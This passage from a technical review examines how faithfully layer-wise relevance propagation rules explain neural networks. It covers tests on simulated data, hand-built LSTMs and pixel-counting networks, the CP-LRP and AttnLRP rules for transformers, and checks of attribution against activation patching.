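Some similarity between the maps for different answers is reasonable, because the evidence for "sphere" and the evidence against "cube" are on the same object. But a faithful map should distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, and maps made with the z+ rule cannot. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the map would not show the change.

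This test covered only the z+ rule. The composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers located the target objects nearly as well, and those layers can carry negative relevance. Repeating the wrong-answer comparison with that composite would take little work and would show whether users have to choose between maps that locate the object and maps that explain the answer.

### A sensor that records only noise

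Researchers can also simulate the data, so that they know which inputs contain information about the target. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, did this with a linear model that has only two inputs, much like the two sensors and the background hum described earlier:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

output = x₁ − x₂ = signal

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 6 and 5 and the output is 1. The table shows the results of three LRP rules for this case, along with their root points.

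| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Root point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −5 | (0, 0) |
| w² | 0.5 | 0.5 | (5.5, 5.5) |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | (5, 5) |

As in the earlier example, LRP-0 describes the computation correctly but could mislead someone who wanted to learn about the signal. The z+ rule correctly puts the whole signal in x₁, but an engineer reading its map wouldn't learn that the output would change by 5 if the second sensor failed.

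Kindermans and colleagues define the best attribution for a linear model as each weight multiplied by the signal part of its input. Here that gives 1 and 0, the same as the z+ rule. In deep Taylor decomposition, this means using the noise alone, (5, 5), as the root point. Their method, PatternAttribution, estimates this point for every neuron from data, using how each input varies with the neuron's output.

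PatternAttribution answers the complaint that root points are arbitrary, because it uses the data to determine them. But the map is now meant to show where the signal is in the data, which isn't always the same as what the model did with its inputs.

The z+ rule does not filter out noise in general. It got the right result here only because the noise had a negative weight. Suppose instead that the noise lowers the first reading, so that x₁ = signal − noise, and the model adds the two inputs. With a signal of 6 and noise of 2, the inputs are 4 and 2. Both LRP-0 and the z+ rule give them relevances of 4 and 2, but by the standard of Kindermans and colleagues, the right answer is 6 and 0.

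No rule that uses only the weights and a single input can always be right about the data. Suppose x₁ is a person's income, x₂ is their spending and the output is their savings. If income is 6 and spending is 5, the weights, inputs and output are the same as in the first sensor example, so LRP has to give the same map. But spending does count against savings, so 6 and −5 is now a good description of both the data and the model. Kindermans and colleagues emphasise that you can't tell from the weights alone which part of the input carries the signal.

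### Variables that help without being informative

Statisticians call an input like the second sensor a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target on its own, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) calculates how several methods treat a suppressor in a classification problem with two inputs. It uses a definition that Wilming and others proposed in 2022, which counts an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the target.

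The best possible classifier gives the suppressor this weight:

w₂ = −w₁ · c · s₁ / s₂

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are how much the noise in each input typically varies. If the noise varies equally in both and c is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is −0.8 times that of the informative input. A linear model's gradient equals its weights, so the suppressor gets a nonzero score whenever the noise is correlated.

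Removing the suppressor also makes the predictions worse, so it would count as important in a removal test. Wilming and colleagues see this as a fault in removal tests, but it is one only if a map should be true to the data. A map that left the suppressor out would mislead someone who wants to know what the model relies on.

An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and many other methods assigned importance to suppressors. According to the study, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

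The distinction matters when people act on a map. Suppose a model predicts a disease from a blood measurement that also rises with age, but age is unrelated to the disease. The model may use age only to correct the measurement. A map that gives age negative relevance would be accurate about the model, but a doctor shouldn't conclude that older patients are at lower risk. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns against intervening on such inputs, because changing one can alter the model's output without affecting the condition it predicts.

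### A trained network may ignore the design

Simulated data are also limited because they show which inputs a network could use, but not which ones it learned to use. For example, in *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two pictures, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. When shown only the small shapes, it was still always right, but when shown only the central shapes, it was right half the time, no better than guessing.

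A map that marked both shapes would match the researchers' design but misdescribe the network. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues note that their network could have inferred an object's shape from its shadow, which is outside the target region.

### Four networks built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided the problem by setting the weights of four LSTM networks by hand. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Its gates control how much it stores, keeps and passes on. Hao used LRP-ε and treated the gates as constants, so no relevance went through them.

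| Task | Mechanism | Letters or brackets that matter | What LRP-ε marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more a's than b's? | A counter that goes up for a and down for b | All of them, with opposite signs for a and b | Nothing in an opening stretch with equal numbers of a and b |
| Does the string contain ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with gaps? | Seven counters | Both letters of the pair | Only the second letter |
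| The same task | A record of the current state and latest letter | Both letters of the pair | Only the last letter of the string |
| Which closing bracket should come next? | A stack of the brackets still open | The last open bracket | That bracket most strongly, and other open ones less |

The string aabbb shows the first failure. After four letters the counter is back at zero, and the last b takes it one step below. LRP-ε divides the final value in proportion to what contributed to it. The counter's previous value was zero, so it gets no relevance, and none passes back to the first four letters. Their total of zero is right because the two a's and two b's cancel, but their individual scores are wrong because deleting any one of them would change the count. Gradient × input gave each letter a score with the expected sign.

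This failure depends on the counter returning almost exactly to zero. Hao also built versions with looser gates, where the counter stopped slightly short of zero. With the tightest gates tested, 99.8% of strings had a balanced stretch with no relevance. Looser gates reduced this to 6.5%, and the network still gave the right answer for 99.8% of strings. The problem might therefore be less common in trained networks, where exact cancellation is less likely.

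The second failure seems more worrying. In the string acb, the network adds to a counter when it reads the b, because an a came earlier. It doesn't add the a itself to that counter. LRP-ε gave the a no relevance, although the answer would change without it. Trained networks probably contain many conditions like this, because they are useful.

The two networks for this task classify every string identically but got different maps. Because the networks work differently, the difference alone isn't a fault. But both networks depend on the earlier letter, and neither map shows it. Hao confirmed this with a removal test that repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest relevance until none of the four pairs remained. The best possible order required deleting 42.7% of a string on average. LRP-ε's order required deleting 64.3% on the network with counters and 96.0% on the other, compared with 96.1%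 for a random order.

LRP-ε did much better on the brackets. The gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all gave zero everywhere because the network used tanh functions in the range where their curves are flat. LRP-ε doesn't use the slope, so it could still pass relevance back.

The pattern of relevance also matched the mechanism. The network weights the brackets on its stack by powers of two, so the top one always decides the result. LRP-ε gave the top bracket the most relevance and the others progressively less, with negative relevance for brackets of the wrong type. When the network's output was that no bracket was open, LRP-ε gave the opening brackets negative relevance, which fits the part of the memory that records whether the stack is empty. This is strong direct evidence that an LRP map can describe how a network works, at least for this rule and this mechanism.

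### Counting pixels

Zhang and colleagues built larger networks by hand, with an architecture like that of an image classifier. One has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. It counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30, so a picture with 100 white pixels gives 10. Only the white pixels matter, and they all matter equally.

Zhang and colleagues ranked LRP first, with Integrated Gradients and a relative of DeepLIFT close behind. All three were nearly perfect. The researchers don't name the LRP rule they used.

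However, the test is easier than it looks. Black pixels have a value of zero, so any rule that distributes relevance in proportion to contribution gives them none. All the relevance also has to pass backward through a single number, the pixel count. The layers that calculate the remainder can therefore only rescale the whole map or reverse its sign, and the scoring ignores both changes. LRP's success shows that it can divide a sum among equal parts, but provides very little evidence about how well it handles the more complicated calculation of the remainder.

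A second network decides which of four colours covers the most pixels. Zhang and colleagues count pixels of the winning colour as positive evidence and pixels of the other three as negative. LRP marked only the winning colour. This may be correct, because a colour's score before the softmax is the number of pixels of that colour, and LRP usually starts from this score. The other colours matter only once the softmax compares the scores. So a user who wants to know why the network chose red over blue has to explain the difference between the two scores, whatever rule they use.

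This network also made it possible to check removal tests against a known answer. Zhang and colleagues gave it extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained network might. They then replaced pixels with black, which the network had no instructions for, and ranked eight explanation methods by three common tests. (LRP was not among the eight.)

| Test | Agreement with the known answer, unpredictable network | Agreement, predictable network |
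|---|---|---|
| Adding the most relevant pixels first | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Removing the most relevant pixels first | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The numbers are rank correlations across only eight methods, so they are rough. But they support the suspicion that damaged pictures distort removal tests. The damage doesn't have to be visible, since the true background colour was a very dark grey that most people would struggle to tell from black.

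### From built networks to trained ones

A method that fails on a hand-built network does not work on every network of that kind. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, success on one such network proves much less, because the method might still fail on another.

Results can also depend heavily on the mechanism someone chooses to build. Zhang and colleagues detect whether a whole number x is greater than 4 with a small circuit equivalent to this:

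ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5)

At x = 8 the two parts are 4 and 3, so the output is 1. LRP-0, with biases in the denominator, sends 8 units of relevance to x through the first part and −8 through the second, for a total of zero. The z+ rule ignores the subtraction and gives x the full unit. That seems better, because the output would fall to 0 if x were 0.

But the z+ rule did worse than LRP-0 on the earlier network that subtracts D from A + D. The z+ rule gave half the relevance to D, even though D doesn't affect the output. Both circuits subtract one neuron from another, yet they favour different rules. Whoever chooses the circuit can therefore choose which rule does better, unless there is independent evidence that trained networks contain circuits like it.

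Small hand-built networks may also be an unfair test of the γ rule and of composites, which were designed to cope with the erratic slopes of deep trained networks. A circuit with a handful of neurons doesn't have that problem. Hao tested only LRP-ε, so neither his results nor those of Zhang and colleagues can show which LRP rule is best.

A more decisive test would start with a deep convolutional network built by hand to solve a task in a known way. Researchers would then train it on noisy pictures until its weights and slopes were about as irregular as those of an ordinary classifier. They could check whether it still used the original mechanism by changing the activations of hidden neurons. Preserving the mechanism would be difficult, since training might replace it with another.

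The mechanism should include evidence against an answer, a condition like the a in acb, and an input that cancels out. The researchers would fix the rules and the scoring in advance and explain at least two answers for each picture. They could then check the relevance of the hidden neurons, as well as the pixels, against the known mechanism. If the z+ or γ rule beat LRP-0 on several such networks, that would be a good reason to replace the network's real slopes with others.

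## Do the rules made for transformers settle the choice?

The older LRP rules don't cover the products of activations in transformers. The two main ways to divide a product's relevance between its factors are CP-LRP, which sends all of it to one factor, and AttnLRP, which shares it between both. Each has a theoretical argument and good test results to support it.

### Why transformers need other rules

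A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. (Image transformers do the same with small patches of a picture.) In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others in three steps:

1. The layer computes a query for the token and a key for every token, and compares the query with each key. Each comparison gives a match score.
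2. A softmax turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. The layer also computes a value for every token. The output is the average of these values, weighted by the attention weights.

Suppose two tokens have match scores of 1.1 and 0 and values of 4 and 2. The softmax gives attention weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

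In an ordinary neuron, the weight is fixed and the activation gets all the relevance of their product. Here both factors depend on the text, and gradient × input counts their contributions more than once. It assigns relevance of 3 and 0.5 to the two values, which already accounts for the whole output, then adds about 0.41 each for the query and the keys, for a total of 4.3. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out the size of this error in general. It depends on the covariance between match scores and values, that is, on how far the tokens that match well also have high values.

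The other difficulty is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a group of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. If all the activations double, the standard deviation doubles too and the result stays the same. Gradient × input adds up to the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, so here the total is almost zero. According to the formula of Ali and colleagues, the fraction of relevance that survives is

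ε / (ε + variance)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance is left.

### Treating the attention weights as constants

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed, treats the attention weights as constants while it computes the explanation. The attention layer then acts as an ordinary layer with fixed weights, so LRP-0 applies.

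relevance of vᵢ = R · Aᵢvᵢ / ΣAv

The two values in the example get relevances of 3 and 0.5, which add up to the output. CP-LRP also freezes the standard deviation in layer normalisation, so that only subtraction and multiplication by a constant remain. The software marks the frozen quantities as constants and runs gradient × input, so CP-LRP is still a gradient method, applied to a partly frozen network.

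Ali and colleagues describe their rules as "ad-hoc" and justify them by conservation and test results. The drawback is that no relevance can reach the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights. If the query in the example had matched the second token instead, the attention weights would have swapped and the output would have been 2.5, yet CP-LRP gives the query no relevance. LRP-ε with constant gates had a similar problem on Hao's hand-built LSTMs, where it gave no relevance to an earlier letter that determined how the network processed a later one.

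The tests covered nine collections of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. Starting from an empty input, Ali and colleagues added the most relevant parts first and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. CP-LRP scored best on all nine. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, it scored 0.908 and gradient × input scored 0.847.

They also froze each part separately. Freezing only the standard deviation gave 0.907 on SST-2, almost the whole improvement, while freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855. On IMDB, a collection of longer reviews, freezing only the attention weights lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911. These results are strong evidence for the normalisation rule, which AttnLRP also uses, and much weaker evidence for treating attention weights as constant.

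### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation. Their method gives half the relevance of each product to the value and half to the attention weight:

relevance of vᵢ = relevance of Aᵢ = ½ · R · Aᵢvᵢ / ΣAv

It then passes the attention weights' relevance back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual match scores zᵢ:

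relevance of zᵢ = zᵢ · (relevance of Aᵢ − Aᵢ · total relevance of the attention weights)

Finally, it divides the relevance of each match score equally between the query and the key. (These formulas are for an output that is a single number. With a longer output, an attention weight adds up its shares from all the numbers.)

| Rules | First value | Second value | Match scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
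| CP-LRP | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.96 |

The equal split has a good argument behind it, because Shapley values also divide a product equally if absent factors are set to zero. (The argument covers one product at a time, which is why moving brackets in a longer product can change the map.)

The softmax rule is designed to lose some relevance. If both match scores were 0, the attention weights would be 0.5 each and the output would still be 3. Achtibat and colleagues compare this to a bias and let it absorb part of the relevance. The actual match scores raised the output from 3 to 3.5, so it seems right to assign them some relevance, although the 0.21 they receive is less than half of that increase. If the two values were equal, how attention was split between them wouldn't affect the output, and the rule would correctly assign the match scores no relevance.

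Earlier researchers tried to conserve all the relevance here, either by spreading the bias's share over the match scores or by passing each attention weight's relevance directly to its match score. In the example, passing it directly would give 0.25 units to the second match score, which is 0. The next step would divide by that score, making the relevance explode. When Achtibat and colleagues applied these two rules to a question about Mount Everest, relevance values reached about 10¹⁵ and the maps looked like random noise. So there are clear technical reasons to reject some rules, even if several reasonable ones remain.

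### AttnLRP's results

Achtibat and colleagues mainly used the removal test that subtracts one area under the curve from another. For two models that answer questions about a passage, they instead measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Model and task | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 1.72 | 2.50 |
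| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, question answering | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B-16, photographs, γ rule | 6.06 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP did best in every comparison, but its lead varied widely. The largest gap on question answering was for Mixtral, which has parts that Flan-T5-XL lacks. A softmax in Mixtral chooses which groups of neurons handle each token, and some of its other layers multiply activations together. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these parts, so the result is only partly about attention. The question-answering test also assumes that the model relies on the answer in the passage, an assumption they acknowledge isn't entirely accurate.

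The name CP-LRP doesn't always refer to the same set of rules, either. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early implementations had no LRP rule for the activation functions between attention layers. A comparison with such an implementation therefore tests the handling of activation functions as well as the choice between constant and variable attention weights.

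The image transformer ViT-B-16 gives the clearest comparison between the choice among older rules and the choice among new ones. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with LRP-ε in the linear layers and 6.06 with the γ rule there. Switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP then added 0.13. For this network, the choice between the two older rules changed the score about 27 times as much as the choice between the new ones.

Achtibat and colleagues say users need to tune γ to the model and the data. For language models they kept LRP-ε, because the maps showed no visible noise. So AttnLRP's rules for attention are derived, but the choice of rule for linear layers still depends on tuning and on how the maps look.

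### Different winners on BERT

You et al. compared the two sets of rules on BERT, a 12-layer language model. They trained it further to classify the short texts of SST and the longer reviews of IMDB as positive or negative. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time. They also ran the removal test in both directions and subtracted one result from the other.

| Ranking | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal score |
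|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP predicted the effect of masking one word much better, while AttnLRP did slightly better overall on the removal test. AttnLRP was better at finding the most important words. When the most relevant words were removed first, the output averaged 0.05 with AttnLRP's order and 0.22 with CP-LRP's. But CP-LRP was better at finding words the model didn't need. When the least relevant words were removed first, the output averaged 1.00 with CP-LRP's order and 0.88 with AttnLRP's.

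On IMDB, AttnLRP and CP-LRP were almost equal on leave-one-out, and CP-LRP did better on the removal test. With LLaMa 2, AttnLRP had done better on a removal test on the same collection. So the better rule can depend on the network, even for texts from the same source.

Leave-one-out scores come from actual changes to the input, but when You and colleagues ranked the words by those scores, the ranking did slightly worse than both LRP methods on SST's removal test and less than half as well on IMDB's. This is probably because a long review often makes the same point several times, so removing one word may change little. Leave-one-out is better for checking whether one particular word was necessary, while the removal test is better for finding a short list of the words that led to the decision.

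You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule. The rule uses slopes at the actual match scores, which can be a poor guide to the large change when a token is removed. In the two-token example, masking the first token leaves only the second value, so the output falls by 1.5. Masking the second token raises the output by 0.5, because its low value was pulling the average down. Both sets of rules give the second token positive relevance, so both get the sign wrong.

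You and colleagues also switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP one layer at a time. This helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP could be better in earlier ones. The natural next step would be a composite with different attention rules at different depths, which would give users one more choice for each layer. They tested only one trained transformer, though.

### Conservation and localisation

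Nishankar and colleagues used conservation to choose between the two sets of rules. Their method, HiLRP, is for image transformers that merge neighbouring patches or restrict which patches can attend to each other. In their comparison, CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance and AttnLRP kept 0.29, so they built HiLRP on CP-LRP. On a standard image transformer, however, AttnLRP's softmax rule was better at locating objects.

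The two-token example shows how AttnLRP can lose so much relevance. In a single attention step, it keeps 1.96 of the 3.5 units, and the softmax's bias term absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues intended this and count the absorbed relevance as preserved. The gap between 0.82 and 0.29 may therefore reflect a disagreement about how to count absorbed relevance more than an error in AttnLRP.

Nishankar and colleagues also ran AttnLRP on five networks that contain operations it has no rules for. The pointing score is the share of 100 photographs in which the pixel with the highest relevance was on the object. The totals are fractions of the output, so a total of 1 would mean exact conservation.

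| Network | AttnLRP: pointing | AttnLRP: total | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

Where AttnLRP had no rule, the software used the plain gradient, and normalisation layers then cancelled the relevance. This is a good reason not to apply AttnLRP to such networks without new rules, but it doesn't test AttnLRP on the networks it was made for.

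Maps whose relevance scores added up to zero still pointed to the object in 80% to 93% of the photographs, so a user who checked only whether the maps looked sensible would not have noticed the failure. The pointing test is lenient because most of the objects are large and near the centre. Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed blob in the middle of every picture scored about as high as the test allows.

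HiLRP's own totals range from 0.13 to 0.77. Its steps between tokens conserve relevance almost exactly, but the γ rule in the layers nearest the pixels does not. Conservation also proves little about a map, because dividing every value in the EfficientViT-B1 maps by 0.13 would give roughly the right total without changing which pixels stand out.

Conservation is more convincing as a check on the software. If a single normalisation layer runs without its special rule, the relevance can fall to zero without any error message. HiLRP checks for such layers and stops if it finds one.

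Nishankar and colleagues compared the maps with Shapley values for image segments, which they preferred to the uninformative Faithfulness Correlation. HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. For Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer's activations and gradients, the correlations were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08. The test used only 50 photographs, so each figure is uncertain by about 0.06, and HiLRP clearly beat Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2. It beat Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods on all three networks. But the comparison didn't include AttnLRP, so it can't show that HiLRP did well because it holds attention weights constant.

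HiLRP also requires a choice of γ, which Nishankar and colleagues set to 0.25 in most layers and 0.05 in EfficientViT's convolutional layers. They found that, for every network, γ affected where the relevance fell, and they concede that the final map "rests on a choice the theory does not determine".

### Automatic rules and word order

HiLRP sorts a network's operations into four types: multiplying by fixed weights, multiplying activations together, normalising or gating, and rearranging. Each type has one rule, so a new network built from these operations needs no new derivation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which takes automation further. It follows the graph of operations that machine-learning software records as it runs a network, and normally handles each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived. When it has to postpone a step,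 it stores the operation's calculation and relevance rule in a "promise" to complete later.

This saves users from writing separate code for every architecture, and it may prevent mistakes like leaving out a normalisation rule. But someone still has to choose the relevance rule for each operation.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) raises a different problem. It argues that explanations of transformers lack positional attribution, which assigns relevance to a token's position. Attention alone doesn't register word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. Some models add this information to the token's own numbers at the start, so a relevance score for those numbers covers both the word and its position. In "dog bites man", we can't tell from such a score how much depended on the word "dog" and how much on its coming first.

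Other models, including LLaMa 2, use position only when they compare queries with keys. CP-LRP then gives position no relevance, because it passes none through the attention weights. AttnLRP passes relevance to the queries and keys, but if it treats the positional step as multiplication by fixed numbers, all the relevance goes to the words. To explain the effect of word order with either rule, a user needs to treat position as a separate input.

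### Replacing activations inside the model

The tests of CP-LRP and AttnLRP so far concern input tokens and pixels. LRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons, and researchers can check those scores by changing the neurons. Achtibat and colleagues gave one example with Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a neuron that responded to texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron linked to sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This confirms that the two neurons together could influence the output, but one example with two simultaneous changes can't show whether the relevance scores were accurate.

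Activation patching is a more systematic test. Researchers run the model on an original text and on a second text that differs in some important way. They run it on the original again, but replace one internal activation with its value from the second text, and record the change in the output. Doing this for every part of a large model takes a very large number of runs, so researchers often estimate the change from the gradient:

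gradient estimate = (new activation − old activation) · slope

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the slope with a number from LRP:

RelP estimate = (new activation − old activation) · relevance / old activation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6. If its activation on the second text is 1, RelP predicts a change of (1 − 3) × 6/3 = −4. If we replaced the activation with zero, the predicted fall would be 6, the same as the neuron's relevance. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to make either estimate for every part of the model.

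They tested both estimates on 100 pairs of texts. The first text in each pair was similar to "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". The second swapped the two people's roles. They measured how well each estimate correlated with the results of actual patching. The table covers the residual stream (a running total to which every layer adds its output), the outputs of the attention layers, and the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which consist of ordinary neurons.

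| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Feed-forward: gradient | Feed-forward: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

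Across the eight models in the study, RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where the gradient was already very accurate. RelP's results were weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the high correlations may not carry over to today's much larger models.

RelP also helped find circuits, which are small groups of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. They kept the parts with the highest scores, replaced the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the original performance remained. The circuits found with RelP preserved about as much performance as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

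### Which rules RelP supports

These are some of the best results for LRP on the inside of a network, but they don't favour either CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simply followed the gradient through attention, and in the linear layers they used LRP-0, which gives the same result as the gradient. The improvement therefore came from the other rules. One freezes the standard deviation in normalisation layers, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP both do. Another replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. Qwen2 and Gemma2 also multiply activations together in their feed-forward layers, and there RelP splits the relevance equally between them.

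A small example shows why freezing the scale can help. Suppose a normalisation step divides the numbers 3 and 4 by their length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, and we are interested in the first result, 0.6.

| Numbers after patching | Actual change in first result | Gradient estimate | Estimate with length frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 4 | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| 6 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first replacement leaves the length at 5, so the frozen estimate is exactly right. The second doubles the length, so the gradient is right instead. Swapping two names in a sentence probably changes the pattern of activations more than their overall size, which would explain why the frozen version works so well in the RelP tests. This justifies the normalisation rule for this kind of comparison, but the rule might do worse if the second text greatly changed the size of the activations.

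The same reasoning doesn't extend to the γ or z+ rule, which RelP's experiments left out. To compare these rules fairly, researchers could keep RelP's normalisation and activation rules fixed and vary only the rule for linear layers. They could then vary only the attention rules, using CP-LRP in one version and AttnLRP in another. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues themselves suggest choosing the attention rules more carefully, because the gains were weaker on attention outputs.

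### Is patching better evidence than removing inputs?

Patching is better evidence about a network's internal computation because, unlike removal tests, it can distinguish networks that behave identically. For example, in the network that subtracts 2A + B from 6A + C, we can set each hidden neuron to zero and compare the result with that neuron's relevance. When A = 1, B = 3 and C = 1, the hidden neurons are 7 and 5 and the output is 2.

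| Hidden neuron set to zero | Actual fall in output | LRP-0 relevance | z+ relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + C | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 2A + B | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A fall of −5 means a rise of 5. The z+ rule is exactly right about the first neuron but misses the second. LRP-0 is right about the second but greatly overstates the effect of removing the first. Patching can therefore expose errors that removing inputs would not reveal, but the same rule doesn't always do better on this test.

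Patching also shares some of the problems of removal tests, such as compensation by other neurons and unnatural combinations of activations. Its results depend on the choice of second text, just as the results of deleting pixels depend on the fill value. Patching shows that a part influences the output without showing what that part calculates.

Good agreement with patching also supports only the scores that researchers checked. RelP's correlations are for whole layers' outputs at particular tokens, on sentences built from a few templates. An input word's relevance depends on many further steps, and errors can build up across them. The results are a good reason to use RelP to find important parts of a model in similar tasks, but anyone relying on LRP's map of the input still needs to test that map.
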